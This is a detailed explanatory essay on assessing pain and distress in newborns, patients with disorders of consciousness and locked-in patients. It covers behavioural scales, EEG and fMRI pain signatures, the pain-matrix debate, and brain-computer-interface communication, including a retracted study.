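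Lejeune, Thibaut and colleagues (2019), in *Can the Nociception Coma Scale-Revised be used in patients with a tracheostomy?*, support the cut-off of 2 that an earlier multicentre study proposed. By that rule, the woman is clearly positive. Of their 125 patients, 87% scored at least 2 after nail pressure, and 79% scored below 2 at rest. Comparing pressure with rest is an easier test for the scale than comparing pressure with taps, because any response to touch counts in the scale's favour. About half of the patients were also in the 2012 study, so the two results are not independent.

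Lejeune and colleagues themselves doubt that a cut-off of 2 is useful for identifying painful conditions. Pulling the hand away scores 2 points, so a patient who shows only this reflex would test positive.

In *Nociception Coma Scale Revised allows to identify patients with preserved neural basis for pain experience* (2020), Bonin, Lejeune and colleagues looked for a cut-off score too high for reflexes alone to produce. From a database of 209 patients, they picked those who could be presumed to feel nothing because they appeared vegetative on repeated bedside examinations and their PET scans showed severely reduced glucose use across the cortex. Thirteen of these patients had pain-scale scores, which ranged from 0 to 4 during nail pressure or while staff moved their limbs, so the researchers set the cut-off at 5. By this rule, the woman who scored 4 tests negative.

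The researchers then compared the 13 patients with 13 others who had scored 5 or more. The higher scorers used more glucose across the whole brain and had better-preserved activity in the left insula, a region involved in processing pain. This fits the idea that they could feel the stimulus. However, ten of the 13 higher scorers had already shown signs of awareness at the bedside, and such patients generally use more glucose than vegetative ones. The other three appeared vegetative, but all of them had preserved activity in the insula on both sides.

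A cut-off based on the highest of 13 scores is not very secure, because a fourteenth patient from the same group could have up to a 1 in 14 (7%) chance of scoring above it. The cut-off also depends on the assumption that patients with such PET scans feel no pain, which nobody can check by asking them.

The higher cut-off misses many patients. Of 65 minimally conscious patients, only 15 (23%) reached 5 points after nail pressure. The other 50 showed signs of awareness in other ways, and many of them probably felt the pressure. The proposed cut-offs compare as follows.

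| Cut-off | Study and patients | Scored at or above it after nail pressure | Scored below it otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Lejeune and colleagues, 125 patients, mixed | 87% | 79%, at rest |
| 3 | Chatelle and colleagues, 27 vegetative | 96% | 89%, after taps |
| 4 | Chatelle and colleagues, 37 minimally conscious | 83% | 95%, after taps |
| 5 | Bonin and colleagues, 65 minimally conscious | 23% | 98%, without painful stimulation |

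A cut-off of 2 is meant to show that the nervous system has registered something harmful, and a cut-off of 5 that the cortex was probably involved. The woman's score of 4 supports the conclusion that her nervous system registered harm, but leaves open whether her cortex was involved. Bonin and colleagues advise staff to treat a score of 5 or more as potential pain, and stress that patients with lower scores may also need pain relief.

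They go further and claim that patients who score below 2 cannot perceive a stimulus as painful. Their data do not justify this, because a fully aware patient with paralysed limbs and face would score 0.

### Whether painkillers lower the score

A score that reflects pain should fall after an effective painkiller. An earlier study in intensive care found this, but it had no placebo and the staff knew which patients had received a drug. Bonin, Binda Fossati and colleagues ran a small trial without these weaknesses, reported in *Evaluation of the effect of analgesic treatment on signs of nociception-related behaviors* (2021).

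They first scored 18 patients while a physiotherapist moved their stiff limbs for 15 minutes. Fifteen showed signs of potential pain, and only five of these were already receiving painkillers. *Pain assessment during physiotherapy and noxious stimuli* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2022), a larger study of 93 patients, also found that scores differed between rest, physiotherapy and a painful stimulus.

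Ten of the patients then took part in the drug trial. Each received a painkiller on one day and a placebo on the other, in random order, at least half an hour before the physiotherapy. Neither the patients nor the investigators knew which was which. The painkiller made no significant difference to the scores. During physiotherapy, two patients scored lower with the drug than with the placebo, and four scored higher.

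Chance is one of several possible explanations for the result. If the drug had no effect, at least four of the six scores that changed would still rise about a third of the time, so the increases do not suggest that painkillers made matters worse. Ten patients are also too few to rule out a modest benefit.

The drugs may also have been too weak. Bonin and colleagues favour this explanation and say that most patients received paracetamol, a non-opioid. But their list of treatments shows that five received paracetamol and five received opioids (three tramadol and two oxycodone). The doses could still have been too low, because they were fixed in advance rather than adjusted until they worked, and patients already taking an opioid may have needed much more. Half an hour may also be too short for a drug given by mouth or feeding tube to take full effect.

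The researchers also suggest that the scale may not be sensitive enough. Its levels describe the type of reaction, so the score would not change if a drug reduced severe pain to moderate pain but the patient still grimaced and pulled away. A scale that measured how long or how often the patient grimaced might have detected a difference.

Some of the patients may also have felt no pain, in which case the scale was recording reflexes that the drugs did not suppress. The trial cannot distinguish this from the other explanations. Even a clear fall in scores would not have shown that the patients had been in pain, since opioids can also dampen reflexes and make patients drowsy. A drug trial is still a better test of a pain scale than another comparison of pressure with taps, and a larger trial with stronger drugs and adjusted doses would be worth running.

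### Pain that the test stimulus does not cause

Pressing a fingernail poorly reproduces the pain these patients are likely to have, which comes from stiff muscles, pressure sores, fractures and tubes. Brain injury can also change sensation. *Addressing Pain for a Proper Rehabilitation Process* notes that patients may be numb in one part of the body and oversensitive in another. If the examiner presses a numb finger, the patient may score 0 despite having hip pain.

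In *Nociception Coma Scale—Revised with Personalized Painful Stimulus Versus Standard Stimulation*, Formisano, Aloisi and colleagues (2024) asked staff and relatives of 61 patients what seemed to hurt each one. The answers included opening a clenched hand, straightening a knee and pressing near a bedsore. These personal stimuli produced scores 0.5 to 1.5 points higher, on average, than nail pressure, to which many patients did not react. Part of the difference arose because the researchers chose whichever stimulus had produced the highest scores. But the approach is sensible, and it spares patients an extra painful test by using movements already part of their care.

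### Validation against the stimulus

In all of these validation studies, a "true positive" is a patient who reacted to a painful stimulus. Chatelle and colleagues explicitly define sensitivity as the share of patients who scored above the cut-off after nail pressure, and specificity as the share who scored below it after taps. Nobody knows which of the patients felt pain, so we cannot tell from these figures how often the scale detects it.

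A scale could pass this test perfectly and still measure only nociception. If the patient's hand pulls back by reflex when the examiner presses a nail, and stays still when the examiner taps the shoulder, both results would count as correct even if the patient felt nothing. This is less of a worry for healthy babies or people with dementia, since few researchers now doubt that they can feel pain, and the open question is how much they feel at the moment. It is a more serious problem for patients in a vegetative state and for emulations, because whether they feel any pain is still an open question.

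The opposite error occurs when a person feels pain but cannot show it. All five scales score the face, and all but the PIPP-R also score movement or voice. Paralysis, sedation or weakness can prevent any of these signs. Because of the muscle relaxant, the babies in the 1987 trial would have scored 0 for every facial item during their operations, whether or not they received fentanyl. Only heart rate and blood oxygen would have been left to score, and those also change with blood loss, fever and the drugs.

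Many patients with severe brain injuries breathe through a tracheostomy, a tube in the windpipe that lets air bypass the vocal cords, so they may be unable to make a sound. Lejeune and colleagues compared 28 patients who had a tracheostomy with 37 who did not. Movement and facial scores were similar, but the patients with a tracheostomy had lower voice scores and lower totals. A patient with a tracheostomy who pulls away and grimaces scores 4. Without the tube, the same patient might also have groaned and scored 5, which would have changed the result under the strictest cut-off.

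Maria Fitzgerald, who studies how pain develops in infancy, has moved away from relying on behaviour and heart rate, according to Newswise's *Babies Feel Pain Even if They're Not Crying*. Brain recordings sometimes don't match what a baby's face shows. Bedside staff can also infer distress from the procedure instead of a behaviour score. *New techniques, new challenges* applies this reasoning to intubation, in which a doctor passes a breathing tube into the windpipe. Doctors rarely intubate adults without painkillers or sedatives, and an adult who was intubated awake described feeling about to suffocate. It is reasonable to assume that a baby finds it distressing too, even if the baby lies still. Such an inference works only for procedures that somebody has been able to describe, and only for patients whose nervous systems are similar enough to that person's.

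## Measuring pain from brain activity

Pain scales based on behaviour fail when a patient is paralysed, sedated or too weak to react. Researchers have therefore looked for brain signatures of pain, which are patterns of activity that appear only when something hurts. They record the brain during painful and harmless events, find the pattern that best separates the two, and then measure how strongly it appears in recordings from other people.

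Adults can say which events hurt and how much, so researchers can fit an adult signature to their ratings. For infants, researchers can only fit a signature to the stimulus, assuming that a blade hurts and a touch does not.

### The infant EEG template

Hospital staff take blood from newborns with a heel lance, a spring-loaded blade that makes a small cut in the heel. *Nociception and the neonatal brain* (Gursul, Hartley and Slater, 2019) describes a wave in the EEG at the top of the head about half a second after the cut, which Slater and her co-workers identified in 2010. In 2011, *A Shift in Sensory Processing that Enables the Developing Human Brain* distinguished this wave from the response to touch in 18 full-term infants, using principal component analysis. This method breaks a set of recordings down into a few basic waveforms, and each recording is roughly a sum of these in different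 amounts. One waveform, in the first 300 milliseconds, was stronger after a touch than in the background EEG. Another, between 300 and 700 milliseconds, was stronger after the lance than after a touch.

At first, researchers derived a new version of the later waveform in each study, using some of that study's infants. Green (2018) explains in *Measuring pain in the newborn infant* that a waveform tested on the infants who supplied it will fit them too well, but excluding them from the test wastes participants who are hard to recruit. Hartley, Duff and colleagues (2017), in *Nociceptive brain activity as a measure of analgesic efficacy in infants*, therefore defined a single template in a group of term infants and kept it fixed for all later recordings.

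To score a new recording, software finds the multiple of the template that fits it best. For a single waveform, this amounts to

weight = Σ recording(*t*) × template(*t*) / Σ template(*t*)²

If the template has the values 0, 2, 4, 2 at four moments and the recording has 1, 2, 3, 1, the weight is 18/24, or 0.75. The real calculation covers the period from 400 to 700 milliseconds after the stimulus, at one electrode. Because some infants respond slightly earlier or later than others, the software first shifts each recording by up to 50 milliseconds to best match the template. Such shifts also improve the fit of pure noise, so researchers have to shift the background recordings in the same way. The researchers scaled the template so that a heel lance in a term newborn gives an average weight of 1.

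### Testing the template

Green, who worked on the 2017 study, reports that the researchers compared a real lance with a control lance in 32 infants. For the control, they turned the device sideways, so that the baby felt it against the heel but the blade sprang out without touching the skin. Weights were higher after the real lance than after the control lance (p = 0.04), and weights after the control lance did not differ from the background.

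They next gave 14 infants flashes of light, loud tones, taps on the heel and pinpricks too light to break the skin. Only the pinpricks produced weights above background. Tones and taps caused an earlier wave, which may reflect arousal.

The third test used a local anaesthetic cream that blocks nerves in the skin. The researchers pricked a treated and an untreated foot in each of 11 infants, and the weight was lower for the treated foot in 10 of them. On average, pricking the treated foot produced no more of the waveform than doing nothing. The waveform therefore depends on signals from the skin's nerves. But an electrode on the nerve itself would also record a weaker signal from the treated foot, so the result does not show that the waveform depends on pain.

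Weights after the lance correlated only weakly (0.35) with the facial part of the PIPP-R, the pain scale for newborns, so each measure accounted for about 12% of the variation in the other. Four of the 11 infants who scored 0 for facial expression had a weight above the threshold for a brain response. Green takes this as a sign that staff who judge pain by behaviour can underestimate it.

Those four infants are not much evidence, because the researchers set the threshold so that 20% of background recordings, made with no stimulus, would pass it. At that rate, four or more of 11 infants would pass by chance about 16% of the time. The conclusion may still be right, because *Improving the treatment of infant pain* cites other evidence that harmful stimuli can produce a response in the cortex without any visible reaction.

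Staff can learn little about a single baby from the template using the same threshold. After one lance, 20 of the 32 infants (63%) passed it, compared with about 20% expected without any stimulus. The threshold also varies between studies. It was 0.48 in Green's study, but *Behavioural discrimination of noxious stimuli in infants is dependent on brain maturation* applied the same 80% rule and arrived at 0.34. The template is better suited to comparing groups of infants, for example in drug trials. It does not suit the most premature babies, because before about 34 weeks of gestation, touches and lances tend to set off similar bursts of activity.

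### Correcting for baseline sensitivity

Infants differ greatly in how strongly their brains respond to the same procedure, and in a small trial these differences can hide the effect of a drug. Cobo, Hartley and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying noxious-evoked baseline sensitivity in neonates to optimise analgesic trials*, suggested measuring each infant's response to light pinpricks first. The pinpricks do not cause grimacing or other signs of distress. In nine infants, the response to them explained 77% of the variation in the response to a later heel lance. Researchers can then estimate the effect of a treatment, *c*, from

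lance response = *a* + *b* × pinprick response + *c* × treatment + noise

where treatment is 1 for treated infants and 0 for the others. In simulations of a treatment that cut the brain response by 40%, a trial needed 16 infants per group with this correction and 66 without it to have a 95% chance of detecting the effect.

The researchers used the method to measure the effect of gentle touch. They brushed the legs of 16 infants for ten seconds before a heel lance, at about the speed parents stroke their babies. The average response was 39% lower in these infants than in 15 who were not brushed. The p-value was 0.05 without the correction and 0.026 with it, so the correction strengthened the evidence only a little.

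Cobo and colleagues also compared infants vaccinated before and after their hospital started giving paracetamol an hour ahead of the injection. The average weight was 0.88 in the 15 infants without paracetamol and 0.40 in the 14 who had received it. This was not a randomised trial, so another change at the hospital might explain the difference. The response to pinpricks in nine of the treated infants was the same before and after the drug, which is surprising if paracetamol halves the brain's response. The researchers think nine infants were too few to show an effect.

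*Effect of parental touch on relieving acute procedural pain in neonates* (2024) reports a randomised trial that did not clearly replicate the encouraging result for touch. Parents stroked their babies either before or after the lance. Among the 82 infants analysed, stroking beforehand lowered the average weight by only 0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of 0.42 to an increase of 0.20. If the usual weight is about 1, a 40% reduction lies just inside that interval. Parents may stroke less evenly than trained researchers, but the earlier studies may also have overestimated the benefit.

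### Replication at other hospitals

The template itself has performed better. In *Establishing a standardised approach for the measurement of neonatal noxious-evoked brain activity*, Aspbury, Mansfield and colleagues (2024) registered their analysis in advance and applied the template to infants from two other hospitals. At both hospitals, weights were higher after a real lance than after a control lance, by 0.88 in 60 infants in London and 0.31 in 31 infants in Exeter.

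They had also predicted that the average weight after a lance would be 1.0 at each hospital, give or take 0.2. The London average, 1.33, was above this range. The Exeter average, 0.92, was within it, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a true value below 0.8 or above 1.2. Differences in equipment between hospitals or too few infants may explain these results. In either case, a weight of 0.9 at one hospital does not yet mean the same as 0.9 at another. Aspbury and colleagues state that their results do not make the waveform a direct measure of pain.

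Researchers are still examining the method. *Is noxious stimulus-evoked electroencephalography response a reliable, valid, and interpretable outcome measure*, a protocol from July 2025, describes a plan to pool individual infants' data from existing studies. *Electroencephalography during acute painful procedures in neonates*, a review from April 2026, found that 40 of 44 studies used a heel lance. Researchers know much less about pain that lasts for hours, such as pain after surgery, and a template for the first second after a cut cannot measure it.

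*Machine learning classification of EEG responses to pain-related vs non-pain-related stimulus* (September 2025) tried to extend the approach to premature babies. It compared the second after a heel lance with the second before, when the lancet was resting on the heel. A classifier could tell these apart from the brain's response to the device's click or jolt alone, an explanation that the control lance is used to rule out.

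### The Neurologic Pain Signature

The best-known adult signature is the Neurologic Pain Signature, which Wager, Atlas and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain*, developed from fMRI scans. According to HealthDay's *Functional MRI can be used to assess physical pain*, they ran four studies with 114 participants, using heat to cause pain in healthy people. A program learned a weight for each voxel, positive or negative, so that the weighted sum of the activity would predict how much pain a person felt:

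score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Here *x* is the activity in a voxel and *w* is its weight. The program used only voxels in regions that earlier research had linked with pain. Once the weights are fixed, anyone can calculate the score for a new scan.

According to *Distinct Brain Systems Mediate the Effects of Nociceptive Input and Self-Regulation*, the signature's score distinguished painful heat, in 90% to 100% of participants, from harmless warmth, waiting for pain, remembering pain and looking at distressing pictures related to social rejection. Most of these tests compared two conditions in the same person, which is easier than deciding from a single scan whether someone is in pain.

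The score followed people's ratings more closely than it followed the heat. It was higher on occasions when the same heat hurt more, and it fell substantially when participants received remifentanil, a strong opioid. These results are the best evidence that a brain signature can reflect felt pain as well as nociception, and researchers could obtain them only because the participants described what they felt. Later work extended the signature beyond experimental heat, and *The neurologic pain signature responds to nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory treatment vs placebo* reports an effect of treatment in people with arthritis of the knee.

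However, the signature misses some changes in reported pain. A placebo can make people report less pain, but Zunhammer, Bingel and Wager (2018) found that placebos had only very small effects on the score. They concluded that placebos work mostly through brain mechanisms other than those that process signals from the body. Either people feel less pain while the score stays nearly the same, or they report less pain than they feel. If the first is true even some of the time, an unchanged score does not prove that a treatment failed.

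*A distributed brain response predicting the facial expression of acute nociceptive pain*, a study of healthy volunteers, found that existing brain signatures, including this one, could not predict how much a person grimaced. The weak correlation between brain response and facial expression in newborns may therefore have little to do with their immaturity.

### Applying an adult signature to infants

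Before applying the adult signature to infants, researchers needed to know whether harmful stimuli activate similar brain regions in infants and adults. In *fMRI reveals neural activity overlap between adult and infant pain*, Goksan, Hartley and colleagues (2015) found that 18 of the 20 regions active in adults were also active in infants. The exceptions were the amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex, which are both involved in emotion and in judging how good or bad something is.

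In *Inferring pain experience in infants using quantitative whole-brain functional MRI signatures* (2020), Duff and co-workers applied adult pain signatures to brain scans of newborns who had received mild pinpricks. The Neurologic Pain Signature carried over to the infants, but a second adult signature did not. The second signature predicts differences in pain ratings that stimulus strength and the first signature leave unexplained. Duff and co-workers point out that anticipation, memory and anxiety influence adult pain but may have little influence early in life, which would fit this result.

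The approach has one advantage over the EEG template, because its weights came from people who could describe their pain. But anyone who uses it to infer pain in newborns has to assume that the same pattern also indicates pain in them, and newborns can't report whether it does. Their brains respond to a pinprick in similar places, but this is only indirect support.

### People who cannot feel pain

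Many researchers call the brain regions that respond most consistently to painful stimuli the "pain matrix". These regions include the thalamus, the somatosensory cortex, the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex. *Spatial Patterns of Brain Activity Preferentially Reflecting Transient Pain and Stimulus Intensity* gives two common arguments for treating activity in these regions as specific to pain. The activity appears reliably when people are in pain, and it is often stronger when they report more pain.

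Neither argument rules out the same activity occurring without pain. Suppose, with invented figures, that a region responds to 95% of painful events and 60% of startling but painless ones, and that both kinds are equally common. Only 61% of its responses would then be to painful events. Experiments have found this kind of overlap in healthy people, in whom sudden sounds, flashes and touches can activate much of the pain matrix. *From the Pain Matrix to Functional Networks*, a review from June 2026, says that the responses depend heavily on novelty, expectation and attention.

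In *The "pain matrix" in pain-free individuals*, Salomons, Iannetti and colleagues (2016) tested the idea more directly. They scanned two people with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare condition present from birth, and four healthy people of similar age while pricking the back of each person's right hand with a pin. The healthy volunteers rated the pain at 3.2 out of 10 on average, according to Health Imaging, and the other two felt none. Radiology Business' *The 'pain matrix' may only be peripherally related to pain* reports that the two groups nevertheless had the same patterns of brain activity. Since a pinprick is also a sudden touch, the activity may have reflected how strongly it attracts attention.

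A comparison of only two people with four others could miss a real difference. But a single clear case of the activity without pain is enough to show that the activity does not guarantee pain.

Defenders of the Neurologic Pain Signature can reply that it depends on more than whether these regions are active. *Pain*, an article on the pain matrix as an information network, stresses that the signature is a particular pattern across many regions, including how their activity varies together. Two events could therefore activate the same regions and still produce very different scores. On this view, the results from the pain-free volunteers and the loud noises count against the pain matrix but not against the signature.

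That is a fair answer to the general objection, and the signature's success in separating pain from warmth and social rejection supports it. But those tests used painless events that were mostly less startling than a pinprick. A harder test would be to prick people who cannot feel pain and calculate their scores. If the scores stayed low, the defenders' case would be much stronger.

Cobo and colleagues point out that the infant template's waveform did not appear after lights, sounds and touches that aroused the infants about as much as the pinpricks did. This makes it less likely that the waveform reflects attention. It could still reflect either pain or only nociception, because a pinprick differs from a flash of light in both respects.

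*Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* is also evidence that people can feel pain without much of the pain matrix. It describes a patient who had lost large parts of the insula, anterior cingulate cortex and amygdala on both sides of the brain. The patient's reports, facial expressions and bodily reactions all indicated normal pain, and at times excessive pain. Activity in the insula is part of the argument for the strictest cut-off on the Nociception Coma Scale-Revised, so this case weakens that argument too.

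### Sugar before a heel lance

Nurses often put sugar solution on a newborn's tongue before a painful procedure. *Improving the treatment of infant pain* cites a review of 74 studies with more than 7,000 infants that found sugar effective for short procedures. Most of that evidence comes from behaviour and heart rate. In 2010, Slater and her co-workers ran a blinded, randomised trial that also recorded EEG during a heel lance. Sugar lowered the behavioural scores but did not change the brain's response to the lance or the reflex that pulls the leg away.

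Gursul and colleagues, who include Slater, think sugar probably reduces distress without reducing the processing of the harmful stimulus. A baby who tastes something sweet may cry and grimace less while the signal from the heel reaches the cortex as strongly as before. If repeated nociception harms the developing brain, sugar would not prevent that harm. It could also do harm if staff see a calmer baby and decide it needs nothing stronger. Green adds that young mice given sugar repeatedly had less white and grey matter as adults, although nobody has shown this in humans.

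The other interpretation is that sugar does relieve pain, but at a stage the waveform does not capture. The template measures only 300 milliseconds of activity at one electrode. *Multicentre, randomised controlled trial to investigate the effects of parental touch*, the protocol for the parental touch trial, acknowledges that the measure does not reflect all aspects of the pain experience. In adults, placebos can lower reported pain with hardly any change in the Neurologic Pain Signature. Similarly, sugar could make a baby's pain feel less bad without changing the signal that arrives.

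Other recordings give conflicting results on whether sugar affects the brain's response to pain. Two studies with near-infrared spectroscopy found no effect, while another found that glucose blocked or weakened the response to a heel lance. An EEG study that measured frequencies instead of the waveform also found an effect. Gursul and colleagues give more weight to the 2010 trial because it compared the lance with a harmless control and analysed only the part of the response specific to the lance. That makes it a better test of nociception, but not necessarily of whether the babies felt less pain.

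Other treatments separate the two measures in different ways.

| Treatment | Behavioural scores | Brain response |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar | Lower | Unchanged in the 2010 trial; mixed results with other methods |
| Local anaesthetic cream | Lower in some studies, unchanged in others | Lower after pinpricks |
| Paracetamol | Unchanged in most studies | Lower after vaccination, in a non-randomised comparison |
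| Morphine | No detectable change | No detectable change, in a trial stopped early because of breathing problems |

Anaesthetic cream shows nearly the opposite pattern to sugar. Babies may still cry after the cream has numbed the skin, because someone is holding them down in a strange place. *Nociceptive Cortical Activity Is Dissociated from Nociceptive Behavior in Newborn Human Infants* reports that stress can also make behaviour and brain response diverge. So a low behavioural score can't stand in for a low brain response as evidence of comfort, or the reverse.

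The trial supports the conclusion that sugar does not stop the signal from the heel, but it does not show that the babies suffered as much with sugar as without it. Since sugar may or may not reduce suffering, it is sensible to give a drug that reduces the signal, where a safe one exists, and to keep comforting the baby as well.

### Pain responses in unresponsive adults

The same dispute affects adults with disorders of consciousness. *Brain processing of pain in patients with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome* divides the pain matrix into two networks. A lateral network, which includes the somatosensory cortex and the back of the insula, represents the location and strength of the stimulus. A medial network, which includes the anterior cingulate cortex and the front of the insula, represents how unpleasant the stimulus is.

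In 2002, Laureys and colleagues used a form of PET that tracks blood flow to study 15 patients in a vegetative state. They stimulated a nerve at the wrist with electric pulses that healthy volunteers found very unpleasant or painful. In the patients, the pulses activated the midbrain, the thalamus and the primary somatosensory cortex, where signals from the body first reach the cortex. The pulses activated the secondary somatosensory cortex, the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex in the volunteers but not in the patients, so the signal seemed to reach the patients' primary somatosensory cortex without spreading further.

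Boly and co-workers repeated the experiment in 2008 with five minimally conscious patients. Their brains responded much more widely, in a pattern similar to that of healthy volunteers. The researchers concluded that such patients may well feel pain and need pain relief.

The objections to the pain matrix apply to both studies. If people who cannot feel pain show the full pattern, finding it in a minimally conscious patient does not prove that the patient feels pain. Nor does the lack of a response in the insula and anterior cingulate cortex prove that a vegetative patient feels nothing, if a person with severe damage to those areas can still suffer. The conclusion about minimally conscious patients is still safer, because they have already shown signs of awareness at the bedside, and it is plausible that an aware person whose brain responds normally to a painful stimulus feels pain.

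The American task force that called vegetative patients "unaware and insensate" in 1994 relied mainly on a different argument, that pain is a conscious experience and these patients cannot feel it because they are unconscious. *Pain Perception in Unresponsive Wakefulness Syndrome May Challenge the Interruption* accepts that pain and suffering both seem to require consciousness. The weaker premise is that these patients are all unconscious, because some with this diagnosis respond to commands on fMRI or EEG. Some of those results may be false positives, but if even a few are genuine, the task force's conclusion is wrong for those patients. It may well be true for the others, and the 2002 scans are consistent with it, but doctors cannot yet reliably tell the two groups apart.

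## Detecting distress other than acute pain

When researchers measure the brain's response to a heel lance or a pinprick, they know the moment of contact and can use the second before it as a baseline. Fear, confusion, loneliness and low mood rarely begin at a moment researchers can identify. A patient may have been frightened ever since waking on a ventilator, which leaves no calm period for comparison.

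Moods also change slowly, so even a full day of EEG covers perhaps only two or three of them. A fever, a sedative or poor sleep could explain any difference in the EEG between them.

Researchers can get around this by provoking a feeling at a known time. Graham (2021), in *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, describes an experiment in which two patients diagnosed as vegetative heard jokes and ordinary sentences while electrodes recorded their facial muscles. In one patient, as in healthy people, the smiling muscle was more active after jokes and the frowning muscle was less active. In another experiment, a patient who had been unresponsive for 16 years watched a suspenseful film, and their brain activity closely followed that of healthy viewers. These results suggest that some patients can still feel amusement or suspense, but they don't show how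 a patient feels once the film is over.

### Suffering without pain

Hawkins argues that the deeper source of suffering in unresponsive patients may be existential distress, meaning anguish about their situation and the loss of their purposes. She notes that people often care more about the emotional, social and spiritual sides of their lives than about physical complaints such as pain. She also cites the philosopher Peter Wessel Zapffe, who thought that people limit anguish by distracting themselves and suppressing troubling thoughts. She considers both defences unavailable to these patients.

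Graham lists more specific causes of distress. A covertly aware patient may follow a conversation without being able to join it, feel invisible, or notice a relative's grief and feel guilty. Such patients can be compared to people with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can paralyse within days, who can develop hallucinations, anxiety and depression during long stays in intensive care.

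Both writers show what could distress a patient, but neither offers a way to measure that distress. Some kinds of distress also require more cognition than others. To grieve for a lost career, a patient has to remember it and understand that it is over. Fear probably requires much less, and Hawkins thinks it may persist in patients with little remaining cognition. A patient who fails every test of memory and language may therefore still feel fear, even if they can no longer grieve for their career.

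### A patient's answer about pain

The most direct way to detect distress is to ask the patient. Scott Routley, a Canadian, had shown doctors no sign of awareness in the 12 years since a car accident, although his parents believed he was conscious. In 2012, BBC's *Vegetative patient Scott Routley says 'I'm not in pain'* reported that he had answered questions in an fMRI scanner by imagining playing tennis for "yes" and walking around his house for "no".

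Owen's team first asked the patient questions with known answers. According to the University of Oxford, these included whether his name was Scott or Mike and whether the year was 1999 or 2012. He also identified a care worker he had met only after the accident. Graham counts twelve correct answers over several sessions. Nobody could check his answer about pain, but someone guessing between two options would get even ten questions right only once in 1,024 attempts on average. He continued to appear vegetative in bedside examinations.

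Routley's success on the checkable questions is a reason to trust his answer about pain. In *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 49% of 51 participants reported pain. For a rough calculation, suppose that Routley was as likely to be in pain as they were, and that the scanner gave the right answer 90% of the time. One "no" would then lower the probability of pain from 49% to about 10%, and three would lower it to about 0.1%.

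Repetition helps this much only if the errors are independent. A patient who misunderstood the question or reversed the code could give the same wrong answer every time. Published accounts of Routley's case disagree about the code. The University of Oxford says that imagining tennis meant "yes", while East Idaho News' *Man in Supposed Vegetative State Communicates* reports that it meant "no" and that he imagined tennis when asked about pain. One account may be mistaken, or the team may have changed the code between sessions. Either way, check questions in the same session are essential, because the same scan could mean "yes" or "no" depending on the code.

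A reliable "no" would show only that the patient wasn't in pain when asked. It wouldn't show whether he felt pain when staff turned him in bed, or whether he was lonely. He did answer that he enjoyed watching hockey on television, which counts against Hawkins's view that distraction is unavailable to such patients, at least in his case.

Hawkins warns that patients tire and their attention fluctuates, so few could manage a detailed conversation. The most frightened or confused patients are presumably the least able to do the task, so the answers researchers collect will tend to come from patients who are coping better. Questioning is also slow. In *Single-session communication with a locked-in patient by functional near-infrared spectroscopy*, researchers needed five and a half minutes per question and asked only three, though they could check the results against the patient's eye movements.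 *Towards the use of functional near-infrared spectroscopy as an assessment tool*, from April 2026, still describes yes-or-no communication with unresponsive patients as largely experimental.

### The retracted study of completely locked-in patients

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) gradually destroys the nerve cells that control movement. Some people who accept a ventilator eventually lose even their eye movements, which is called the completely locked-in state. In *Brain–Computer Interface–Based Communication in the Completely Locked-In State* (2017), Chaudhary, Xia and colleagues claimed to have communicated with four people in or entering this state. The patients heard statements such as "Berlin is the capital of France" and thought "yes" or "no" while a near-infrared cap measured blood oxygen in the brain. The researchers reported that a classifier identified more than 70% of the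 answers correctly.

Three patients also repeatedly answered "yes" when asked whether their lives were good. The researchers urged caution about these answers, but according to PLOS, Niels Birbaumer, who led the work, hoped that more patients would now choose to live on a ventilator when they needed one.

Spüler (2019), in *Questioning the evidence for BCI-based communication in the complete locked-in state*, reanalysed the published data and found no detectable difference between the signals for "yes" and "no". The original test had treated the 20 measurement channels on the head as independent, although their signals were highly correlated, much like counting related EEG trials as separate evidence. When Spüler assigned the labels "yes" and "no" at random, the same test still found a significant difference in all ten attempts. His own classifier was right 49.4% of the time on average and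 did not do significantly better than chance on any of the 42 days.

Another weakness is that the average accuracies in the paper's results table, including those above 75% for three patients during the question sessions, leave out every day on which the classifier failed to beat chance. Random guessing could also produce a high average if the bad days were left out. The omission doesn't explain why the classifier beat chance on 10 of the 14 days of these sessions, which Spüler could not explain either.

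The German Research Foundation (DFG) announced in *Scientific Misconduct* (2019) that Birbaumer and Chaudhary had misrepresented their work. It found that they had not filmed all the examinations, although they claimed to have done so, had analysed individual patients' data only in summary form, and had left out a lot of data without saying so. The journal's *Retraction* (2019) followed in December. The foundation did not rule on whether the method works, and according to Scientific American, Birbaumer said that he stood by his studies. His lawsuit against the foundation ended in a settlement in 2022. According to DFG (2022), the settlement left the sanctions largely intact, but the court made no final finding on the alleged misconduct.

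The answers about quality of life are therefore not evidence. Opinion questions need especially good checks, because a false "yes" to "Is your life good?" looks like good news, whereas a wrong answer about the capital of France shows that the classifier is faulty.

### Spelling with an implant

Birbaumer's group later obtained much better evidence from one man with ALS. Surgeons placed two arrays of 64 tiny electrodes in his motor cortex (Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues, 2022, *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient*). Asking him to imagine movements produced no consistent signal, so the team turned the firing rate of selected neurons into a tone he could hear. He learned to raise the tone for "yes" and lower it for "no", and used these answers to choose letters that a computer read aloud.

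He attempted to spell on 107 days and produced intelligible text on 44 of them, at about one character a minute. Three of the researchers, who knew the context, judged which text was intelligible. But even a generous reader could not find requests for goulash soup, an album by the band Tool, or a Disney film to watch with his son in noise, so the content of the sentences is a check that a single "yes" doesn't provide.

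He could also raise matters that nobody had thought to ask about. He asked for gel on his eyes more often, a different head position, and a new bed, all for ordinary discomforts that a carer could relieve immediately. However, the study concerns one man, and he spelled nothing intelligible on most of the days he tried. The researchers also acknowledge that more sensitive equipment might have detected some muscle control, in which case he would not have been completely locked in.

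### Surveys of people who can still answer

Most people with locked-in syndrome can communicate with their eyes, so researchers can ask them directly about their lives. The best-known survey, by Bruno and colleagues (2011), had 65 participants. Graham reports that 72% said they were happy and 82% were satisfied with their personal relationships. But 40% were dissatisfied with their social participation, only 21% spent most of the day on activities they considered important, and 7% expressed a wish for euthanasia.

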